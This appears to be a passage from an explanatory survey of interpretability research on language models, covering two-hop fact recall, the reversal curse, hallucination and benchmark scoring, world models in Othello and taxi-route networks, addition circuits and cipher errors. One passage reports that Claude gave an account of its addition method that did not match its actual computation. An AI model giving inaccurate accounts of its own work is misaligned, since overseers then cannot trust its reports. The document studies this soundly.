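Some questions need two stored facts. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model must recall which state Dallas is in and then that state's capital, unless it has memorized the whole sentence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps that led Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer "Austin", as well as the swap of Texas for California mentioned in the previous section.

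Researchers studied how a language model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers, with 30 million features that are easier to interpret than neurons, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to the others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated others that make the model more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features led to "Austin", although the Dallas features also contributed directly, without going through Texas.

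The team then checked the steps in the real model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for naming a capital produced completions that weren't capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from the same question about Oakland, the model changed its answer to "Sacramento". A model that had only memorized the sentence about Dallas would not be expected to do this.

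Replacements other than American states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer, so the second step may not treat all places alike. The team also chose examples where the method worked. They estimate that it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The experiment therefore shows that a model can combine two stored facts internally, but it doesn't establish that models usually do so.

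### The reversal curse

Each link in this chain runs in one direction, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model can learn such a link in one direction and have no trace of it in the other.

"The Reversal Curse" describes an experiment in which GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, was trained on facts about fictitious people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact was paraphrased 30 times, with the name and description always in the same order. When the description came first in training, the model was right 96.7% of the time if the question gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1% of the time if it gave the name and asked for the description. For other facts, where the name came first in training, accuracy was 50.0% when the question kept that order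 and 0.0% when it reversed it. In these reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set.

Larger datasets, more paraphrases and examples of other facts in both orders did not help models recall a fact in reverse order. Yet a model such as GPT-4 can easily reverse the fact if the sentence stating it is in the prompt. The failure is therefore in how training stores the fact, not in the model's ability to infer what the sentence implies.

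An associative memory would behave this way. A matrix that stores vkᵀ returns v when it receives k. To return k from v, it would also need to store kvᵀ, and training on sentences in one order doesn't encourage this. ROME edits have the same limit. After an edit changes the Space Needle's location, the model needs a second edit before it names a different landmark for Seattle. By contrast, a fact in the prompt is represented in the activations at several positions, and attention can look up either part from the other.

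Real facts give a similar but less extreme result. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named them 79% of the time. Given one of those parents, it named the celebrity child only 33% of the time, even with ten attempts per question. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son when given her name. Developers may have trained GPT-4 to avoid discussing private individuals, which could contribute to the gap, but Llama models without such training showed the same gap. It probably arises because far more texts go from the celebrity to the parent than the reverse, though nobody outside OpenAI can check GPT-4's training data.

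Later research supports the idea that word order is the cause. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) separates word order from the meaning of inverse relations and finds that models can learn what an inverse is and still fail. Training on both orders made accuracy nearly equal in both directions. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) examines why the problem is less severe in language models that learn to fill in gaps anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next token. It also warns that some tests swap words without forming a valid inverse, since "Rex is a dog" doesn't make "Rex" the answer to "What is a dog?"

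In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) still found success rates near zero on reversed facts when they trained a model with a billion parameters on one order only. The same model reached 50% with a different recipe for the training data, so the curse isn't an absolute limit of models that predict the next token. It is less clear how much it affects the largest current models. Their training data probably includes most well-known facts in both orders, and a reasoning model could get around the problem by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother.

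People have a milder version of this difficulty. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards. But someone who has just learned who composed "Abyssal Melodies" can normally also say what Uriah Hawthorne composed. Someone who can't will usually still find the right title more familiar than a random one.

### Known names and unknown answers

A model can produce an answer even when it hasn't stored the relevant fact. When Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku continue the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". Michael Batkin is not a known athlete, but the name of a sport is the most likely continuation of such a sentence. When a user asked in a chat which sport he plays, the model replied that it had no record of him.

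The difference comes from the later stages of training. In a chat, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. When the model recognizes a name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, "known entity" features suppress this default and the model answers. The researchers made the model hallucinate by activating the "known entity" features for Batkin, and it named a seemingly random sport. Suppressing those features for Jordan sometimes made the model express doubt.

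This mechanism depends on whether the name is familiar, and a name can be familiar even when the model doesn't have the answer. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The "known entity" features were weakly active, and when the team suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher.

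The account is incomplete. Most of these interventions had to be much stronger than the activity that occurs naturally, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

### Facts seen once and tests that reward guessing

The circuit explains why one model gave one false answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a statistical reason to expect false statements from any model trained to predict text, even if its training data contains none.

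They start from a simpler task, in which a judge sees a mixture of true statements and random false ones and has to tell them apart. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting the statements to which it gives a high probability. Leaving out small corrections, Kalai and colleagues prove that:

share of false statements generated ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged

Spelling follows patterns, so a good model misjudges few spellings and makes few spelling mistakes. But if a person's birthday is missing from the training data, there is no pattern to infer it from, and the judge can do no better than random guessing, which has an error rate of 1/2. The formula then implies that nearly every date the model generates for such people is wrong.

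To estimate how many people's birthdays are missing from the training data, suppose the data contains 1,000 statements of birthdays, 200 of them about people whose birthday appears nowhere else. Removing one statement at random would have a 20% chance of removing a person's birthday from the data entirely. The next statement from the same source should have roughly the same chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the data. Based on this estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly trained model to be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The birthdays that appear once mainly help estimate how many are missing, and the model may still get those particular birthdays right.

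The exact theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the number of training examples N grows:

(35 + 6 ln N) / √N

The guaranteed error rate is still about 19% with a billion examples, but it falls to about 8% with a million. The theorem assumes that the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that its probabilities match how often things occur in the data. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had derived a similar bound for a setting without questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

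A model can avoid all these errors by giving up calibration. A program that answers only from a fixed list or with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", never hallucinates. Later training could move a language model towards this behaviour, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score.

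They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. At 80% confidence, a model's expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95% confidence, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5 points, so it should answer.

The theorem is sound for facts without a pattern, but the claim about benchmarks rests on reasoning about incentives. Kalai and colleagues don't measure how much hallucination the scoring causes or how much their remedy would prevent. The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests that developers can train a model to decline to answer despite these incentives, at least when it doesn't recognize the name.

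### How human confabulation differs

Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in an exam. Both can score better by guessing than by admitting uncertainty, but a student usually knows that she is bluffing. Models carry some information about their own uncertainty, and researchers can partly predict from a model's activations whether its answer is correct. The Karpathy example suggests that this information doesn't always control the output.

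Models' made-up answers also resemble confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries report false memories without intending to deceive. Like models, these patients fill a gap with something plausible. But people who sincerely misremember a date tend to give the same date when asked again. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Inconsistent answers are therefore a useful warning that a model is guessing.

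Healthy people can also mistake familiarity for knowledge. Someone may feel sure they know the title of an actor's latest film, but when they try to recall it, often nothing comes to mind, and they notice. A language model's final step always gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, so a failed lookup doesn't leave a blank. Asked for a birthday, the model answers "I don't know" only if training has made that response more probable than any of the 365 possible dates.

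### Facts that no document states

A model can also use what it has stored to give correct answers that don't appear in its training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 in *Connecting the Dots* on distances and directions between known cities and five places with names such as "City 50337". One example put City 50337 16,900 km from Sydney, but no document identified the city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to ones it had memorized.

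After about 5,000 such examples per place, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, that it was in France, and what people eat there. It did so without writing out any reasoning. It gave these answers clearly more often for the right code names than for the wrong ones, which the researchers tested as a check.

In other tasks, models trained on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether a coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function that connected them and calculate its inverse. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the tasks given to both. However, the ability was unreliable and failed completely on some functions.

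When the researchers put up to 200 examples into the prompt instead, without letting GPT-3.5 reason in writing, it essentially failed to identify the cities. This is the opposite of the reversal curse, where a model can easily use a fact in the prompt but not one from training. Geometric memory may explain the result, though this is a conjecture because the experiment did not examine the model's internals. The easiest way to predict thousands of distances may be to move the internal vector for City 50337 close to the one for Paris, so that everything the model has learned about Paris also applies to the new name. The questions also start from the name used in training, so the model can recall the links in the direction it learned them.

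*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes related results showing that models can put into words a behaviour they learned only from examples, and that they absorb more from sources that other training data has shown to be reliable. Treutlein and colleagues point out that if a developer removes every document that states a dangerous fact, a model may still be able to infer it from the documents that remain.

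## Whether models learn the structure behind the data

The model that identified City 50337 as Paris had inferred something about the source of its training data that no document stated. Researchers use the term "world model" for a fuller version of this, in which a model internally encodes the state and rules of the process that produced the data. A network trained on records of a board game would have a world model if it encoded where the pieces are and how they move, as well as which moves tend to follow which.

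### Why prediction can require hidden states

Training only scores a model on the next token, but a good prediction can depend on things that never appear in the text. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. At any moment it is in one of three hidden states: about to produce the fixed 0, the fixed 1 or the random digit. Someone who starts reading in the middle can only assign a probability to each state. These probabilities together are a belief state, and each new token changes them:

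new belief in state j ∝ sum over all states i of (belief in i × probability that i produces the token and leads to j)

The results are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the first digit is a 0. It was either the fixed 0, with probability 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 0, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The first case is twice as likely, so the fixed 1 comes next with probability 2/3.

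| Digits seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Probability that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit. But if that digit is 0, the one after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A reader who remembered only the prediction would have lost information needed one step later. A transformer can look back at the earlier tokens, so it may not need to keep the two cases apart. Shai and colleagues tested whether it does so anyway.

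Researchers trained small transformers on sources whose hidden states they knew. One source had three hidden states and three tokens. The possible beliefs about its current hidden state, plotted as points in a triangle, form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. When the researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the network's final running vector to the correct beliefs, the same fractal appeared. It also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs between inputs, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the pattern did not come from the fitting method.

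A second source produced two random digits and then a third that depended on whether they were equal. Many of its 36 belief states lead to the same next-token prediction, but the transformer still represented them differently. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched the distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The full pattern could be read only from all the layers together.

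This is good evidence that training a network to predict the next token can produce an encoding of hidden states, at least for sources with three to five of them. Natural language would need far more belief states than a network has dimensions, so a language model could only hold a compressed version of them. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they don't establish that the network predicts by updating these beliefs.

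### A board learned from lists of moves

Researchers have made that kind of intervention in a network trained on the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A single move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so the legal moves depend on the whole position.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from random legal games of Othello. Each token was the name of a square, and nothing in the data described the board, the colours or the rules. The network, Othello-GPT, almost always predicts a legal move, and there are far too many possible games for it to have memorized them.

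The team trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the network's activations. They then altered the activations until the probe read a board with one disc flipped, and let the computation continue. The network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. On average, its list of moves contained 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the intervention. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, for which the network can't have stored any moves.

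The original probe was a small nonlinear network, so it might have computed part of the board state itself, and a linear probe did much worse. Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg removed most of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They found that a linear probe works well if it reads each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of black, white or empty. The network predicts moves for both players, and this labelling lets it use the same rules for each. Adding a vector in the probe's direction to the network's activations was enough to change a disc in its representation of the board and the moves it predicted.

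According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that seven language models of different designs, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, also learned the layout of the board. Othello-GPT therefore encodes the state of the game and uses it, but it may compute that state with many narrow rules that each cover some positions, which other researchers have called a "bag of heuristics".

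### A street map with impossible roads

A network can make legal moves nearly every time without having an accurate model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and continues until the board is full. A move is illegal only if the column is full, so on a board with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it encodes nothing about the board.

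They therefore compared the continuations, many moves long, that a model allows after different sequences. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every token in it a probability above 1%. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should allow the same continuations after both, which they call compression. If two sequences lead to different states, the model should allow some continuations after one and not the other, which they call distinction.

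Their main test used taxi trips in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One training set contained the shortest routes, another contained the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and a third contained random walks. The models produced valid routes for 96–99% of new trips, and the one trained on the shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection from the models' activations at least 91% of the time.

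The new tests gave very different results. The table also includes a test in which the researchers simulated detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones, though a valid route to the destination always remained.

| Training routes | Compression | Distinction: share of the model's differences that are real | Distinction: share of real differences found | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 50% replaced |
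|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% | 97% |

Replacing 1% of turns lowered the share of valid routes from 99% to 69% for the model trained on the shortest routes. Its training data contained only efficient trips, which rarely show what to do after a turn in the wrong direction.

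Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by a model's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route would otherwise be impossible. The random-walk model's map had some streets that were labelled north-west but ran east, and others that would need flyovers. When the team added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors don't explain the model's map.

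The best-known version of this impossible map comes from the model that handled detours well. A model can therefore be quite robust without a coherent map. The other two models' maps were also incoherent, so the difference in robustness has more to do with the variety of routes in training. Similarly, the Othello network trained on random games did well on compression, distinction and detours, while one trained on championship games did badly on all three.

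People's mental maps aren't fully coherent either. In 2017, William Warren and colleagues had people explore a virtual maze with hidden "wormholes" that moved them to another place and turned them by 90 degrees. The participants didn't notice, and learned routes that no flat map could contain. But a lost driver can fall back on general knowledge of streets, such as that going round a block usually leads back to the same road, while the taxi models had only lists of directions to learn from.

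The network's design may cause some of the incoherence. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeated the taxi test using a model with 48 layers instead of 12, but about the same total size, and found substantial gains. Tracking a position takes many sequential steps, and each layer adds one. The paper also removed test trips that needed longer planning than those in training, because a model with a correct map might still invent a street if it planned badly.

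### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler described the orbits of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling objects and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits has also learned the force that explains them.

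They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the model already encoded these quantities in a usable form, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the force. For our solar system, the team gave it the correct force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained the model on forces from thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't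 include distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on separate rules of thumb that don't carry over to a new task. They saw something similar when they trained a Mamba model to output the Othello board. Its boards often contained mistakes but still had the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had apparently kept only as much of the board as it needed to predict moves. Training on Othello still helped with new tasks, though. A transformer that had learned to predict moves could identify which player had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one without that training.

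Two replies from 2026 dispute the result on orbits. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that the extra training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They repeated the experiment but left the orbit model's parameters unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force. In 50 tests on unfamiliar systems, the probe's predictions correlated with the true forces at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a probe on the raw positions. After full retraining, the model's own predictions correlated at only 0.05. Retraining had weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance, which the team attributes to examples in which every star had the same mass.

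Retraining can also overstate what a model has learned. In a simulation of a supernova that no model had learned to predict well, a probe for energy found almost no trace of it, but a retrained model reached a correlation of 0.71. Internò and colleagues therefore make a strong case against using retraining to measure what a model has learned. Their positive claim is weaker, because a model may not use a force that can be read from it, and they chose the layer that gave the best results on the test data. Vafa and colleagues' larger force test also included stars of many different masses, so a lack of variety in the examples may not explain its failure.

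*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) examines why the original model missed Newton's law. The model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones, and the model never fully learned which were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

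Liu and colleagues replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. The new model predicted orbits well, but what it encoded depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less accurately (0.9). With only two, it recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the shape less accurately (0.9).

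A standard formula for short time steps explains why two positions favour the force:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

The two positions supply everything needed to predict the next one except the acceleration, so the network has to compute the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler did. This also predicts better, because noise in any one position matters less. The model given 100 positions had learned real structure, but not the structure the researchers were looking for. The training objective doesn't favour Newton's account if Kepler's gives more accurate predictions.

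Astronomers used Kepler's ellipses for decades before Newton found the law of gravitation, so the model's failure to find it resembles a human one. It is stranger that the model gave a different law for each group of solar systems. A physicist with five incompatible formulas would suspect that at least four were wrong, but nothing in the model's training made it compare them.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

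The networks described so far learned from artificial data or from a single subject. Ordinary addition is one of the few calculations researchers have traced through a large language model. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning from Dallas to Austin, also examined how the model completes "36+59=" without writing out any steps.

The model computes 36 + 59 along two paths at once. One path combines rough sizes, something near 36 and something near 60, to get a total of about 92. The other handles only the last digits, using features for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which lead to an answer ending in 5. The final layers combine the two results. Any ten consecutive numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so if the rough path narrows the answer to 88–97, only 95 is left.

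This is a rule that works on unfamiliar sums, since the same last-digit features are active for 36 + 59 and 126 + 49. They are also active in texts that don't mention addition, such as a list of references where the model has to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. But schools teach a different method, in which a child adds 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. The model doesn't carry a digit and relies on the rough path instead.

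Two other studies give different descriptions of addition in language models. In "Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that three mid-sized models encode a number as a point on a helix. The point's position along the helix gives the number's size, and its positions on circles with periods such as 10 and 100 give the number's remainders when divided by those periods. The models add largely by rotation, much as the small network for modular addition does. In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues looked at individual neurons and found a collection of narrow rules. One neuron might be active when the result lies in a certain range and another when it has a certain remainder, and each raises the probability of the answers that fit.

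These accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A position along the helix gives a number's rough size, and a circle with period 10 gives its last digit, so the helix could supply both of the paths in Claude. The neurons could read the helix and raise the scores of particular answers. However, the studies used different models and methods, and nobody has shown that all the models add in the same way. The main disagreement is over whether so many overlapping rules count as an algorithm.

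The two-path account also suggests that if the last digit is right but the rough total is slightly off, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten, such as 85 instead of 95. A child who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85. The child should make this mistake only in sums that need a carry, but the model could make it in any sum where the rough total is near the edge of its range. These are predictions from the mechanism, not findings of the studies.

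When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This method is correct, but it is not the one they found inside the model. A model can learn to explain addition from the many descriptions of the school method in its training texts, while it learns to produce sums because that lowers the loss. Nothing in the training makes the explanation match the computation. The explanation may be more accurate when a model writes out its steps before answering, because later tokens can then depend on the written carry.

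People misreport their own methods too. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern (1998) gave children arithmetic problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. Most of the children started answering too quickly to have added and subtracted, but still said that they had.

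The human failures mostly concern fast processes that people can't observe. Someone who has just added 36 and 59 by carrying can usually report the method correctly, because they were conscious of each step. An adult may be unable to say how she knows that 6 + 9 is 15, but she is unlikely to describe a procedure of several steps that she didn't carry out. This is a difference of degree, and Claude's false account is more like the children's accounts than like a lie.

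### Equal outputs from disordered internals

If different mechanisms can produce the same answers, we can infer little about a network's internal organization from its good performance. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, such as a separate symmetry rule for each part of a face. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other.

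The evidence comes from small networks that each draw one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained other networks in the usual way to reproduce the same pictures, including a skull, and got practically the same output. They then changed one parameter at a time in both kinds of network. In the Picbreeder network, a change could open and close the skull's mouth while leaving the rest intact, whereas similar changes in the trained network distorted unrelated parts of the picture.

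*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes a more general problem, in which two networks agree on all the usual data but disagree after an intervention. If language models have this problem, they could have gaps in unexpected places even where they do well on tests, and learning something new could damage something unrelated. The taxi models that failed after a few detours would fit this description.

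The comparison shows that ordinary training can produce disorder where a better arrangement exists, but not that it usually does. Training a network to draw only one skull does not reward finding a general rule for skulls. Language models, however, have to predict vast amounts of varied text with limited capacity, which should favour shared rules. The Picbreeder networks were also unusual because people had selected their ancestors partly for the interesting new pictures that small changes produced, so it is not surprising that their parameters control meaningful features.

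Networks can also look disordered because researchers describe them in the wrong terms. Reading the board from Othello-GPT seemed to require a complicated probe until Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg replaced "black" and "white" with "mine" and "yours". Some trained networks are clearly well organized, such as the one that does modular addition with five rotations. Language models are somewhere in between when they add. They encode numbers in a fairly orderly way, but use that encoding through a large collection of narrow rules.

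### World models in larger systems

Researchers have begun to look for world models in language models trained on ordinary text. In one common test, the model reads a description of what several boxes contain and how objects are moved between them, then has to say what is in one box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) studied this task mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a model for computer code. A probe could not find every object from the activations at the last token, as it should have been able to if the model updated a complete picture of the boxes as it read. The evidence suggests that the model gathers the information about a box only once it is clear that the question is about that box.

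This is different from Othello-GPT, which keeps the whole board up to date. A likely reason is that every move in Othello can depend on any square, while a question about one box makes the others irrelevant. A transformer can also look back at the text through attention, so it needs a running summary less than a person who hears the story once. A model can therefore lack a complete picture at the last token and still answer correctly. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models can exceed people at tracking characters and objects in natural stories. In a 2023 study that it cites, text-only models with up to 175 billion parameters had failed the box task completely.

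Models do worse at simulating a world than at answering questions about one. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which a language model predicts the exact state of a text game after each action. Strong models given only a prompt did moderately well at best, and worse on changes that happen without the player acting, such as a pot of water cooling. Models trained further on the same game did much better, which suggests that lack of practice is a large part of the problem.

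*World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the harder task of keeping a simulated world running. The models had to turn story events into correct changes to the world and ensure that earlier events limited what could happen later. Their scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. Every model did worst at checking which events had caused which, though it often got the individual changes right.

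## Errors that come from the training task and the form of the input

A language model that can apply a rule can still get an answer wrong because the right answer is unlikely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Embers of Autoregression* with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". The decoding rule is the same for every message, so someone who can decode one sentence should be able to decode any other.

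### The pull of probable text

Researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with less likely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Given encoded versions of the sentences, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of the originals but only 13% of the shuffled ones. When asked to reverse a list of words, it scored 97% if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

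McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | cipher text) ∝ P(answer) × P(cipher text | answer)

The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how likely the answer is as a piece of text. The second is the evidence, or how well the answer fits the cipher. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, the evidence would be zero for every answer but one, and the prior wouldn't matter. A model that applies it imperfectly also gives some weight to near misses. In one of the altered sentences, GPT-4 decoded the invented name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". With made-up numbers, the calculation might look like this:

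| Candidate | Prior | Evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annathon (correct) | 0.0001 | 0.9 | 0.00009 |
| Annabeth | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

The evidence favours the right name by 18 to 1, but the wrong name is still favoured overall by more than 5 to 1. If the message had contained "Annabeth", a model with the same decoding skill would easily have got it right. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave roughly as if it calculated the two factors separately, not that models actually do so.

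The problem is worse on rare tasks. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12, because forums use it to hide spoilers. When the team encoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The model was trained on so few examples of this shift that it gets only weak evidence from the letters and generates most of the sentence from its prior. Arithmetic shows a similar effect. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2.

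Reasoning models reduce the effect, but the first of them didn't eliminate it. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, even though the rule was no harder to apply. It had much less trouble with rare tasks than earlier models did, except in difficult versions, such as sorting words that all start with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. The effect may remain because the written steps are also predicted text, so the prior can influence each of them.

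*CipherBank* (2025) tested later models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found that all of them made many mistakes with names in two of its ciphers. This fits the explanation, since context gives little help in guessing a name. A model that runs a short decoding program avoids the problem, so whether a product fails on ciphers today may depend as much on its tools as on its model.

### Misspelled signs

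Tests on more recent models have found the same tendency in a different task. Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *When VLMs Trust Context*, generated 781 pictures in which a sign or label contains a misspelled word and the scene suggests the correct one, such as "dolphiin" next to a dolphin. They asked 15 models to read the marked text and return only that. The models gave the correct spelling instead of the printed one in 8% to 59% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 19%.

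Two more experiments support the idea that a prior competes with the evidence. Covering the rest of the picture with grey, which removes the clue from the scene, lowered the rate at which GPT-5.2 corrected the spelling from 30% to 11%. Blurring the word, which weakens the evidence, raised GPT-5.5's rate from 19% to 40%. Reasoning didn't reduce these errors. In two smaller sizes of Qwen3-VL, the reasoning version corrected the spelling more often than the ordinary version, and in the largest size there was no clear difference. One reasoning model, given a sign that read "uher", first wrote down the printed letters, then questioned them and answered "usher".

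These pictures are a stress test, so the rates don't apply to ordinary signs. The instruction didn't say to keep spelling mistakes, and some of the answers may be corrections that many users would want. But the wording of the instruction can't explain why blur and grey masking change the rate.

People make similar errors when their expectations outweigh the evidence. Authors overlook typing errors in their own work because they know what they meant to write. In a study of belief bias by Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983), people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with a believable conclusion, but only 10% of those with an unbelievable one.

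The similarity ends when someone works through a problem step by step. A person who slips while decoding a cipher one letter at a time usually gets a letter wrong, writing "plamned" for "planned", for example. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse is fluent, so a reader who doesn't have the original can't tell that anything went wrong. A person who has learned to shift letters by 13 places also doesn't need to relearn the method to shift them by 12.

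### Letters inside tokens

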